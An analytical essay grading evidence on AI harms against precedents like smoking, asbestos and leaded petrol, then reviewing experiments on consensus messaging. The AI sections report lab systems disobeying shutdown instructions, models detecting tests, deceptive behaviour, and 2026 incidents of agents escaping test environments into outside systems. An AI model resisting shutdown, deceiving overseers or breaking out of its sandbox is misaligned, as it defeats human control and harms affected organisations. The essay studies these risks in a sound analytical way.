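The Surgeon General's office also follows each causal conclusion with a separate section on its implications, which can cover how many cases smoking accounts for and what governments might do. This separation prevents a wish for action from influencing the grade given to the evidence. It also lets officials recommend action on a disease with a "suggestive" grade, as long as they are open about doing so.

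Rothman and Greenland (2005) make a more basic objection in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, arguing that researchers should measure the size of an effect instead of using a list of criteria to decide whether there is one. A regulator choosing between a warning and a ban needs to know the size. But a jury or a parliament often has to decide yes or no, and a grade is easier to use for that than a range of estimates.

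By 2004, the Surgeon General had issued 27 reports since the first, and none had given reason to reverse an earlier finding of cause. But the high standard of evidence also delayed findings. The 2004 report, published forty years after the first, added more diseases to the list of those caused by smoking, including cancers of the stomach, cervix, pancreas and kidney.

More studies don't always make an evidence grade more accurate. Many observational studies found that women who took hormone replacement therapy had fewer heart problems. When researchers assigned women to the therapy at random, heart disease was more common among those who took it. The women who chose the therapy had probably been healthier already, and each new study of such women could repeat the same mistake. A doctor who relied on this large and consistent literature to prescribe hormones for heart protection might have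 harmed patients.

### A century of warnings about asbestos and lead

Governments can also lose decades by waiting. Gee and Greenberg describe one such delay in *Asbestos*, their chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which collects histories of hazards that regulators were slow to control. In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later, a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the last survivor of ten people who had worked in one room.

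In 1906, Murray told a government inquiry that factories now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling asbestos dust, so the disease was less likely. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. Gee and Greenberg accuse Murray of confusing "no evidence of harm" with "evidence of no harm". The evidence would have counted as inadequate on the Surgeon General's later scale, which was a reason to trace the nine workers.

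Two factory inspectors eventually examined 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. None of those employed for less than four years had it, but 66 percent of those employed for twenty years or more did. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969.

The evidence on cancer took longer. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. In 1960, doctors in South Africa published 47 cases of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced asbestos exposure in all but two. By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma. In 1998, Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in common use, and the European Union followed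 a year later.

Experts had therefore agreed on the cause for more than a third of the century between Deane's report and the ban. European asbestos imports didn't peak until the mid-1970s. In 1999, researchers expected about 250,000 more mesothelioma cases in the European Union over the next 35 years. Slow scientific progress explains why governments did little about cancer before the 1960s, but not the three decades of delay that followed.

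The science was slow because mesothelioma appears about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, and lung cancer after 20 to 25. Factories reduced their dust in the meantime, so each study measured the effects of conditions that no longer existed, and the industry could argue that the new conditions were safe. As late as 1964, a study of workers at one regulated factory supported the view that the hazard there had possibly been "completely eliminated".

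Lead in petrol caused alarm almost at once. *Clamped in a Straitjacket* (Needleman, 1997) describes an outbreak of psychosis in 1925 at all three plants that made the additive, in which several workers died. Production paused, and the US Public Health Service called a meeting of scientists. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) reports that many experts there warned that adding lead to petrol would damage health. Production resumed anyway. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, and European countries phased it out between 1998 and 2005. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) contrasts the two years it took to put lead into American petrol with the sixty years that followed.

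The workers' deaths in the plants proved that concentrated lead additive is poisonous, which nobody seriously doubted. They were weaker evidence of harm to the public, who would breathe much smaller amounts for much longer. AI researchers face a similar problem when they use a system's behavior in extreme tests to predict its behavior in ordinary use.

Histories like these are also biased toward early warnings that turned out to be right, such as those about asbestos and lead, so they can't show how many other warnings were false. They do show that evidence can remain graded "inadequate" for decades while people die, especially when nobody funds the studies that would change the grade.

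### Applying the scale to AI

No official body has graded AI harms in this way, so the grades in the table are only an illustration. A claim needs a definite exposure and outcome before anyone can grade it, so "AI is dangerous" is too vague. A specific enough claim would be that voice-cloning tools (the exposure) cause people to lose money to fraudsters (the outcome).

| Claim | Nearest grade | Main gap in the evidence |
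|---|---|---|
| AI image tools cause sexual abuse through fake images | Sufficient | How common the abuse is |
| AI voices and videos cause losses from fraud | Sufficient for individual cases, suggestive for the total | How much fraud would have happened anyway |
| AI makes cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging | Suggestive | Whether better detection explains part of the rise |
| AI enables novices to make biological weapons | Inadequate | Few studies, with conflicting results |
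| AI systems escape human control permanently | Inadequate | No case has occurred |

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The causal evidence is clearest for sexual deepfakes, because when someone uses an AI tool to turn a classmate's photograph into a pornographic image, there is little doubt that the tool produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. In Britain, 15 percent of adults said they had seen pornographic deepfakes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that deepfake sexual violence and AI-generated images of child abuse now circulate more often online, and that women and children suffer most.

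Researchers still don't know how common such abuse is in schools, or how quickly it is growing. Many victims don't report it. The OECD's database of AI incidents shows a steep rise since 2021 in cases that involve generated content, but it includes only known cases, so the count can rise because there is more abuse or because people pay more attention to it.

Fraud is almost as well documented. Criminals have used cloned voices and fake videos to persuade executives to transfer millions and ordinary people that a relative needs money. The mechanism is plausible, since listeners in one study mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80 percent of cases. But fraudsters impersonated executives and relatives long before AI. Some would have succeeded with an ordinary phone call, so the losses in AI-assisted frauds overstate the losses AI has caused. A government could reasonably act against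 voice cloning on the present evidence, but it couldn't say how much money this would save.

The evidence on mental health is weaker. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes have been "linked to" several severe incidents, including deaths. "Linked" only means associated. People in distress may turn to chatbots more often than others do, in which case some of them would have come to harm anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similarly cautious claim about companion apps, that a small share of their tens of millions of users show patterns of increased loneliness.

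### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Both AI bodies accept that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, but it is harder to establish whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to grading AI's contribution by comparing trends in cybercrime between 2024 and 2025 with the evidence that attackers used AI. It rates AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. For the theft of data and passwords, it considers AI's contribution limited and probably secondary to other causes, even though one source recorded an 87 percent rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks.

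The evidence that AI can help attackers is much stronger. In a competition run by a US defence agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion. These findings make a causal link plausible but don't establish an increase in damage, because defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws first. Much of the evidence on attackers comes from AI and security companies, which see attacks that outsiders can't but choose what to publish.

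Biological weapons are even harder to study, because asking people to try to make one would be unethical and could break international law. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, or test a model's knowledge. On one test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, an OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of the experts. But a novice would also need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle these still are.

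In "uplift" studies, researchers compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and their participants may not have been typical. Anthropic later found that its systems, with their safeguards removed, gave substantial help with proxy tasks. In a 2025 randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to steps in working with viruses. Few people in either group completed the main sequence of tasks, and those with AI were not significantly more likely to do so than those with only the internet.

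That trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because with about 75 people in each group and few successes, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Companies have also released stronger models since. The uplift studies are sparse and conflicting, which fits the definition of "inadequate" evidence on the Surgeon General's scale.

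AI companies have nevertheless acted on this evidence. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards against weapons-related requests. OpenAI called its decision "precautionary" and said it had no "definitive evidence" that its model had reached the dangerous level. Anthropic said it could not rule out that its own model had. Unlike Murray, who found a lack of evidence reassuring, these companies treated it as a reason for care. This was easier for them than it would have been for a factory owner, because a filter that blocks a few kinds of request leaves most of the product unchanged.

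### Loss of control

The two AI bodies define "loss of control" differently. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. By this definition it has never happened, and the report judges, from evidence published before December 2025, that systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause it. The UN panel's definition is broader, so a single agent that evades its operators for a few hours could meet it without coming close to a permanent loss of control.

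Most of the evidence is indirect. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring than it was. At the UN report's launch, Bengio spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour", Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

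Laboratory experiments of this kind serve a similar purpose to animal studies in cancer research. They can establish that a mechanism exists before anyone has been hurt, and under IARC's rules enough good animal evidence can support a verdict of "possibly". The AI experiments are weaker evidence than animal studies for two reasons. Researchers often design the situation to provoke the behaviour, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor, whereas laboratory rats change little over decades. No number of such experiments could justify the top grade for a permanent loss of control, because there is no actual case to compare them with.

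### What kind of evidence are the 2026 break-ins?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got out of developers' test environments and into the computer systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published months earlier, had found no reports of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish, a finding these events made out of date. Developers responded by pausing some of their training.

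These incidents are the equivalent of case reports in medicine, which can't show how often something happens because they leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many tests companies ran, how closely they watched them and how many agents could have got out but didn't. Tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary use because their conditions can be extreme, as they were in the lead plants in 1925. For example, a company that wants to measure hacking skill may switch off the safeguards that customers would have and instruct an agent to attack.

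Case reports are much more informative when the outcome is very rare without the suspected cause. The South African doctors needed only 47 patients to make a strong case against asbestos, because hardly anyone gets mesothelioma without it. Linking asbestos to lung cancer required much larger studies, because smoking and other factors also caused the disease. Before 2026, no AI agent was known to have broken out of a test and into another organisation's systems, so a few well-documented incidents since then are sufficient evidence for the narrow claim that AI agents can cause unauthorised break-ins.

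The incidents' implications for AI in general depend on why they happened. Yann LeCun blames engineering failures, while others see systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Both explanations can be right. Epidemiologists, including Rothman and Greenland, often treat a disease as the product of several component causes, each of which may be necessary in a given case. Bengio's three factors (goal, ability and environment) fit this pattern. Better isolation would have prevented some of the break-ins, and they might also have been prevented if the agents had respected the limits of their tasks.

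The incidents don't raise the grade for permanent loss of control, because the developers could step in afterwards. But they weaken one argument against the possibility, which is that current systems could not do anything of the kind outside a laboratory. Their greatest value may be practical, because they gave researchers evidence from real systems while doing far less harm than the disaster researchers fear.

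### The evidence dilemma as a calculation

Both AI bodies describe the evidence dilemma, but with different emphasis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against both acting too early and waiting too long. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the risk of delay and fears that clear evidence will arrive too late to use. At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), which went further than the panel's neutral mandate allows its members to go.

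Whether that is good advice depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a hazard is real, *L* the total harm it would do if nobody acted, *s* the share of that harm that people would suffer while waiting for proof, and *C* the cost of precaution. A government that acts now pays *C* whether or not the hazard is real. One that waits pays nothing if the hazard turns out to be imaginary. If the hazard is real, it suffers *sL* and then pays *C* as well. Acting now has the lower expected cost when

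$$C < p(sL + C), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad C(1-p) < p \cdot s \cdot L$$

In the second version, the left side is the expected waste from guarding against a hazard that doesn't exist, and the right side is the expected harm from waiting.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance the hazard is real (*p* = 0.1), that it would do 100 units of harm (*L* = 100) and that precaution costs 1 unit (*C* = 1). The result depends on how much of the harm occurs before the hazard is proven real.

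| Share of harm suffered while waiting (*s*) | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 | Waiting |
| 0.09 | 1 | 1.0 | Neither |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2.1 | Acting |

Two people can therefore agree that a hazard is 90 percent likely to be imaginary and on how bad it would be if it were real, but still reasonably disagree about whether to act if they differ on how soon the harm would arrive compared with the proof.

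The calculation assumes that precaution works fully. If it prevents only 40 percent of the harm, acting early brings 40 percent of the expected benefit. At *s* = 0.2, the benefit falls from 2 to 0.8, which is less than the expected waste of 0.9, so waiting is better. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules were this kind of weak precaution, with only two prosecutions in almost four decades. Some remedies for AI harms may be no better. In one study, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that people correctly identified from 10.7 to only 21.6 percent.

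It also assumes that the proof is conclusive and that governments act as soon as they have it. This can be unrealistic. With asbestos, experts agreed on the cause in 1964, but Britain took another 34 years to decide on its final ban. People who were exposed in those years also belong in *s*, even if they fell ill much later. A government that knows it will be slow to respond should include that delay when it estimates the harm from waiting.

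For fraud and sexual deepfakes, *p* is almost 1, so the expected waste is close to zero and further proof of harm would add little. The remaining question is which measures work well enough to justify their cost. The calculation is hardest for a permanent loss of control, where the only conclusive proof may be the event itself. In that case *s* is close to 1, and a government that waits for the top grade of evidence will get it too late. The same could be true of an engineered pandemic.

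### When waiting is the better choice

The case for waiting is strongest when precaution would cause large losses. If *C* in the example were 5 instead of 1, waiting would be better at both 0.05 and 0.2. The losses from restricting AI include the benefits people would forgo. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, more than 3 million researchers use the protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold, and radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. Some restrictions could also increase the harm they were meant to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that broad limits on AI for hacking could slow the spread of tools that defenders need.

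A rule can also target the wrong thing. For years, developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. In 2025, more of the gains came from techniques applied after that training and from giving models more computing power while they answer. Rules based on size alone would have missed part of this progress, and companies might by then have organised their work around those rules. Waiting a year or two can produce a cheaper, better-targeted rule, a benefit the simple calculation leaves out.

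Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology implies that *s* is small, while researchers who warn of an intelligence explosion expect it to be large. Each side has some evidence. Fraud and deepfakes have grown in public view over several years, while the 2026 break-ins happened inside a testing process that outsiders can't see.

The formula is also easy to abuse. If *L* is the extinction of humanity, any probability above zero can seem to justify almost any cost, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability. A campaigner could use the same reasoning to demand action against a danger with hardly any evidence. Grades offer some protection because they require a mechanism, studies and an explanation of why other causes don't account for the result. But a government can't tell from a grade of "inadequate" whether *p* is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and the answer in the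 example depends on which it is.

These objections apply less to precautions that a government can easily reverse, since it can stop paying for them once the evidence shows that the hazard is small. Measures that produce evidence sooner would also reduce the harm people suffer before the proof arrives, which makes it safer to wait before adopting more expensive rules. For example, if companies had to report how many tests they run and how often an agent gets out, researchers could begin to estimate a rate from the break-ins.

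## Does telling people that experts agree change what they believe?

Most people never read the studies behind an expert finding. They go by how many experts they think accept it, which researchers call perceived consensus, and they are often wrong. In April 2014, only 12 percent of Americans thought that at least 90 percent of climate scientists had concluded that people are changing the climate, when at least 97 percent had. Consensus messaging means telling people the true figure in order to change what they believe.

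In most experiments, telling people once that experts agree makes their estimates of how much experts agree more accurate. It changes their own beliefs far less and hardly changes their support for public action.

### The gateway belief model

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known account of how consensus messaging works. In its model, a message first raises someone's estimate of how many scientists agree. The person then becomes more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that people cause it, and worries about it more. These beliefs and worries in turn increase support for action. The model assumes that the message affects support only through these earlier steps.

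To test the chain, the researchers questioned 1,104 Americans at the start and end of an online survey. In between, everyone except a control group saw a message about the scientific consensus. The researchers pooled the results for eleven versions of the message, including plain text, pie charts and metaphors. The message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

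The effect shrank at each later step. For every extra point on the estimate, belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points on a 100-point scale, belief that people cause it by 0.15 and worry by 0.07. Multiplying by 12.8 gives gains of about 1.5 and 1.9 points for the two beliefs. The gain for worry comes to about 1.3 points, because both beliefs also increase worry a little. Each extra point of the two beliefs added 0.08 points of support for action, and each extra point of worry added 0.19, so the total gain in support was roughly

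$$(0.08 \times 1.5) + (0.08 \times 1.9) + (0.19 \times 1.3) \approx 0.5$$

Correcting people's impression by nearly 13 points therefore raised support by about half a point. Average support in the whole sample rose by 1.7 points during the survey, so by the model's estimate, the message accounts for less than a third of the rise. The rest presumably had other causes, such as answering the same questions twice.

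The question used to measure support was also easy to agree with. Participants said whether people should be doing more or less about climate change, without having to endorse a specific policy such as a tax or a ban. A later study of the same model, *The gateway (mis)belief model*, used a similar question, and the average answer was 6.16 on a scale from 1 to 7. A message has little room to raise an average that high.

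### Larger tests of the chain

Researchers usually report the effect of a message as Cohen's *d*, which allows them to compare questions with different scales:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with the message} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation of the answers}}$$

A *d* of zero means the message made no difference. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Hedges' *g* is nearly the same measure, with a correction for small samples.

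The meta-analysis *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about scientific consensus had a medium effect on how much people thought scientists agreed (*g* = 0.55) and a small effect on belief in the scientific facts (*g* = 0.12). The results for climate change and genetically modified food were very similar, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on anything specific to the climate debate. There were too few vaccination experiments to draw a conclusion.

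Most of the earlier climate experiments took place in the United States. To test whether their results hold elsewhere, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people online on six continents and randomly assigned each to a control message or one of two consensus messages. The classic message said that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Before reading anything, participants underestimated this figure by an average of 12 percentage points, ranging from 8 in the German sample to 21 in the Chinese one.

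The table gives the effects of the classic message. The last column shows where the average person who read the message would rank among 100 people in the control group, ordered from lowest to highest answer, if the answers followed a bell curve. A rank of 50 means the message had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Rank out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68 |
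| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51 |

Većkalov and her co-authors describe their evidence that the message had no effect on support as weak, but the confidence interval rules out anything more than a very small effect. They conclude that a single message seems insufficient to change people's preferences on major policies.

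Their samples were not representative, since 68 percent of participants had a university degree and 82 percent lived in towns or cities. People who are harder to reach may react differently. Within the samples, the message corrected estimates more among people who hadn't heard it before or who distrusted climate scientists, and slightly more among people on the political right. Van der Linden and colleagues likewise found a larger effect on Republicans than on Democrats. Both results count against the theory that people reject a consensus that conflicts with their politics. A simpler explanation is that these groups started with lower estimates and so had more to correct.

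The second message in the 27-country experiment added that 88 percent of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It worked no better than the classic message, even at convincing people that there is a crisis. One reason may be that participants already knew roughly how many experts held this view, since their average guess was only 4 percentage points too low. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88 percent may not be high enough to convince people, because even a little apparent dissent among scientists can weaken a message.

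### The dispute over policy support

Kahan reanalysed the data from the 2015 experiment in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017). He found that people who saw a consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argued that the original paper did not report this result and that its badly specified statistical model obscured it.

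In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied to criticism of their model. They maintained that the message directly influenced key beliefs. For support for action, they claimed only an indirect influence, through those beliefs, as the model had predicted. They also added a large replication.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Kahan asked whether seeing the message increases people's support for action, which is the total effect. His opponents asked whether the message affects support through one particular route. It can do so even if the total effect is too small to detect or another route cancels it. In the 27-country results, the message had a small effect on beliefs, which favours his opponents, and no clear effect on support for action, which favours Kahan. Campaigners and officials who want a consensus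 statement to change policy need a total effect.

Evidence is also weaker for the later links in the chain than for the first, because researchers randomly decide who sees a message but not who becomes more worried. People whose worry rises during a survey may differ from the others in ways that also make them more willing to support action, in which case the worry itself may contribute little.

Reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them towards a view, could cancel the effect of a consensus message. Rode (2022) cites a 2019 study in which a consensus message indirectly lowered support for climate policy through reactance. The message's total effect on support remained unknown, so the study can't show that the message did more harm than good.

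An experiment's design can also affect its results. If participants have to estimate scientific agreement first, they may guess what the researchers want or feel committed to their first answer. People who see a headline outside a survey aren't asked for an estimate beforehand. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* tested messages about cannabis as a treatment for chronic pain and found that asking questions before the message affected people's later answers. Many of the shifts went against the model's prediction.

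Readers also come across people who deny the consensus. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a consensus message lost most of its effect when participants also saw a petition that disputed it. Warning participants about such misleading tactics preserved up to two-thirds of the effect. The tobacco industry's campaign of doubt after 1964 may have worked similarly, though nobody ran a comparable experiment at the time.

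Some critics think the whole debate gives public belief too much weight. Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017), in *A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging*, argue that a policy response to climate change requires thinking beyond belief in a consensus, and say that their opponents accept this. A voter can believe every climate scientist and still oppose a fuel tax because of its cost. The gateway model leaves out a remedy's cost, fairness and chance of success.

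### When the message led to action

An experiment in the Czech Republic had a much larger practical effect. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 9,650 doctors in February 2021 through the national medical chamber, to which every Czech doctor must belong. Of these, 89 percent trusted the approved vaccines and 90 percent had taken one or intended to. Only 24 percent of the doctors contacted replied, but the result is credible because 88 percent of Czech doctors later got vaccinated voluntarily.

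Most of the public, by contrast, thought that doctors were divided. In a sample of 2,101 adults chosen to resemble the Czech population, the most common guess was that half of doctors trusted the vaccines. Few people believed that doctors were nearly all for or nearly all against vaccination. Bartoš and his co-authors suspect that journalists helped create this belief in a divided profession by giving supporters and sceptics equal time.

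On 15 March 2021, the researchers showed a random half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers and told the other half nothing about the survey. They asked both groups at regular intervals whether they had been vaccinated. By July, when every adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had one. The gap was still there at the end of November. Since 70 to 75 percent of the control group had been vaccinated by then, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by roughly 13 to 16 percent.

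Participants could have lied to please the researchers, so Bartoš and colleagues had a second polling company ask the same people whether they were vaccinated. Only two people who had earlier said they were vaccinated now said they were not, one from each group. The size of the effect is less certain. It was 3.5 percentage points with the planned adjustments and 4.4 after the researchers also adjusted for chance differences between the groups at the start.

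In the climate experiments, consensus messages raised perceived consensus but barely increased support for action. In the Czech experiment, the charts raised people's estimates of doctors' trust in the vaccine and willingness to get it by only 5 to 6 points, measured two weeks later, yet vaccinations rose by almost as much. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is an average guess and the other a share of people, but the experiment clearly shows that a consensus message can change behavior.

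The study didn't test why it worked so well, but three reasons are plausible. People thought a nearly united profession was split, so there was a large mistake to correct. Doctors had also reported what they would do themselves, which is more persuasive than an opinion. Most importantly, participants could act on the information alone and at no cost, whereas someone who supports a climate law still has to wait for parliament.

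Other vaccination studies show that the Czech result is not guaranteed. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* found a fairly large effect on support (*d* = 0.44), but in a small and unrepresentative sample. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports studies from December 2021 in which a consensus message raised perceived consensus by about 10 points but had no demonstrable effect on support for vaccination. People who had refused a free vaccine for most of a year may have been harder to persuade than those still waiting for one in March.

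### How Americans responded to the extinction statement

Studies of AI risk mostly test arguments, emotions or wording, so they are less direct evidence about the effect of consensus. The simplest measure whether people agree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed.

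Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time, 31.2 percent disagreed. Of these, 36 percent said that other problems were more important, often naming climate change. Another 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 percent said that AI was not a threat yet. A further 8.8 percent trusted people to keep AI under control, and the same share stressed its benefits.

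Many people who disagreed with the statement objected to its comparison of AI with nuclear war. One found it "a little extreme", and another thought AI's risks worth considering "but not to that extreme". These people might well support rules for AI, so disagreeing with the statement doesn't necessarily mean opposing regulation. The comparison may help readers understand that the signatories mean mass death and not, say, unemployment, but it also gives readers a reason to disagree with the statement. Rethink Priorities raises this possibility but couldn't test it without showing some people a version without the comparison.

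The "not yet" answers resemble the evidence dilemma. Many respondents seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to prepare now. To address this reasoning, a message would have to explain why precautions take time or why a warning might come too late, not just repeat how many experts are worried.

Agreement also varied between polls. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a campaigning group. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. These figures show how many people accepted the sentence when shown it, but not whether the experts' signatures persuaded them, because no comparison group saw the sentence without the signatures.

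### Which messages about AI have an effect?

People seem to prefer messages about more familiar dangers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four, drawn at random from a list of 18. The messages covered six themes, and jobs came first, followed by children. Inequality and mental health did less well, and extinction came last. For jobs and children, messages about a concrete risk also did better than appeals to consensus.

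This method ranks the messages clearly, but only relative to each other, so a message can come last because it is useless or because the other five themes are even better. Participants also chose what they found compelling, which does not show that it changed their minds, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. The researchers want to mobilise the public and recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children. Their results support this as a way to get attention, but people who worry about jobs may demand retraining rather than safety tests for frontier models.

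Fear can raise concern about extinction, according to *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation. The study tested appeals to fear and hope on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message had the most influence on how risky people thought AI was, and fear was a major driver of support for a pause in development. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for gaining their support for it.

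If this finding is right, it helps explain why the gateway chain weakens where it does. A person may accept that a danger is real, worry about it and still see no point in a law. Assessments that recommend no remedy, such as the 1964 smoking report and the two international AI reports, do little to persuade such a person that a law would help.

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* tested media items on Americans and Dutch people and concluded that such items can raise awareness of extinction risk. Respondents who were more aware of the risk widely endorsed a government role in regulating AI. This correlation doesn't show that awareness led to the endorsement, since people who already distrusted AI may have paid more attention to the items.

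A live debate may have more effect than a short message. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard about a book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the survey answers that 89 attendees gave before and after it. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from the 40–60 percent bracket to the 60–80 percent bracket. The average rose less, from about 50 to 57 percent, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

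People new to the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. The groups are tiny, but the result is similar to that of the climate experiments, where messages had more effect on people who were unfamiliar with them.

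The Harvard survey can't show how a typical audience would react. Its participants had chosen to attend, the results omit half of those present, and 93 percent already agreed with the extinction statement. There was no control group. Soares, one of the survey's two authors, also co-wrote the book and gave the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report more concern, even in an anonymous poll. At most, the results suggest that an hour of argument can shift some interested people's views immediately afterward.

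### Does it matter who delivers the message?

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether the same message about AI persuades more people when it comes from a scientist rather than a journalist. Their experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a discussion paper from the IZA institute in Bonn, involved 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, and others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries. Half the messages were attributed to a scientist and half to a journalist. A control group read no message.

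The content of the messages mattered a great deal. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will help it), the control group averaged 8.5. The positive messages raised the score by 20.5 points and the negative ones lowered it by 29.4. It made little difference who the message came from. The negative message lowered the score by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The source had a significant effect on only one of the outcomes measured, people's preference for fridges with AI.

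The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so readers in both groups could assume that the claim came from a scientist. The result therefore doesn't show that expert authority has no effect. A fairer test would compare a scientist with someone who has no expertise, or one scientist with an official panel. The experiment is better evidence about journalists, who seem able to report an expert finding without making it less persuasive.

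Support for regulation again changed less than belief. The negative messages raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, less than a fifth of their effect on belief. But Brodeur and colleagues found an effect on support for policy, unlike the 27-country climate experiment. Most people had heard about climate change for decades before taking part in a study. Fewer had thought about AI's electricity use, and views on regulating it were probably less settled.

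### What could a consensus message on AI say?

None of these AI studies told a random group of people what share of AI researchers agree on a claim and then compared that group's beliefs with a control group's. The climate and vaccination experiments are therefore the best guide to what would happen if one did, and they suggest three difficulties.

A consensus message about AI risk first needs a suitable number. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found that people gave higher estimates of scientific agreement after reading a message with a figure than after reading one without. For AI, the closest figure is the 51 percent of respondents in AI Impacts' latest survey who saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. A reader could reasonably conclude that researchers are divided. If 88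 percent may be too low to convince people that climate change is a crisis, 51 percent is unlikely to do much to convince them that AI poses a risk of extinction.

*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* gave some participants a message that 97 percent of scientists agreed and others a message that 63 percent did. A similar trial could directly measure the effect of consensus messages about AI, comparing a claim that divides researchers, such as the chance of extinction, with one that most accept, such as the need for more safety research.

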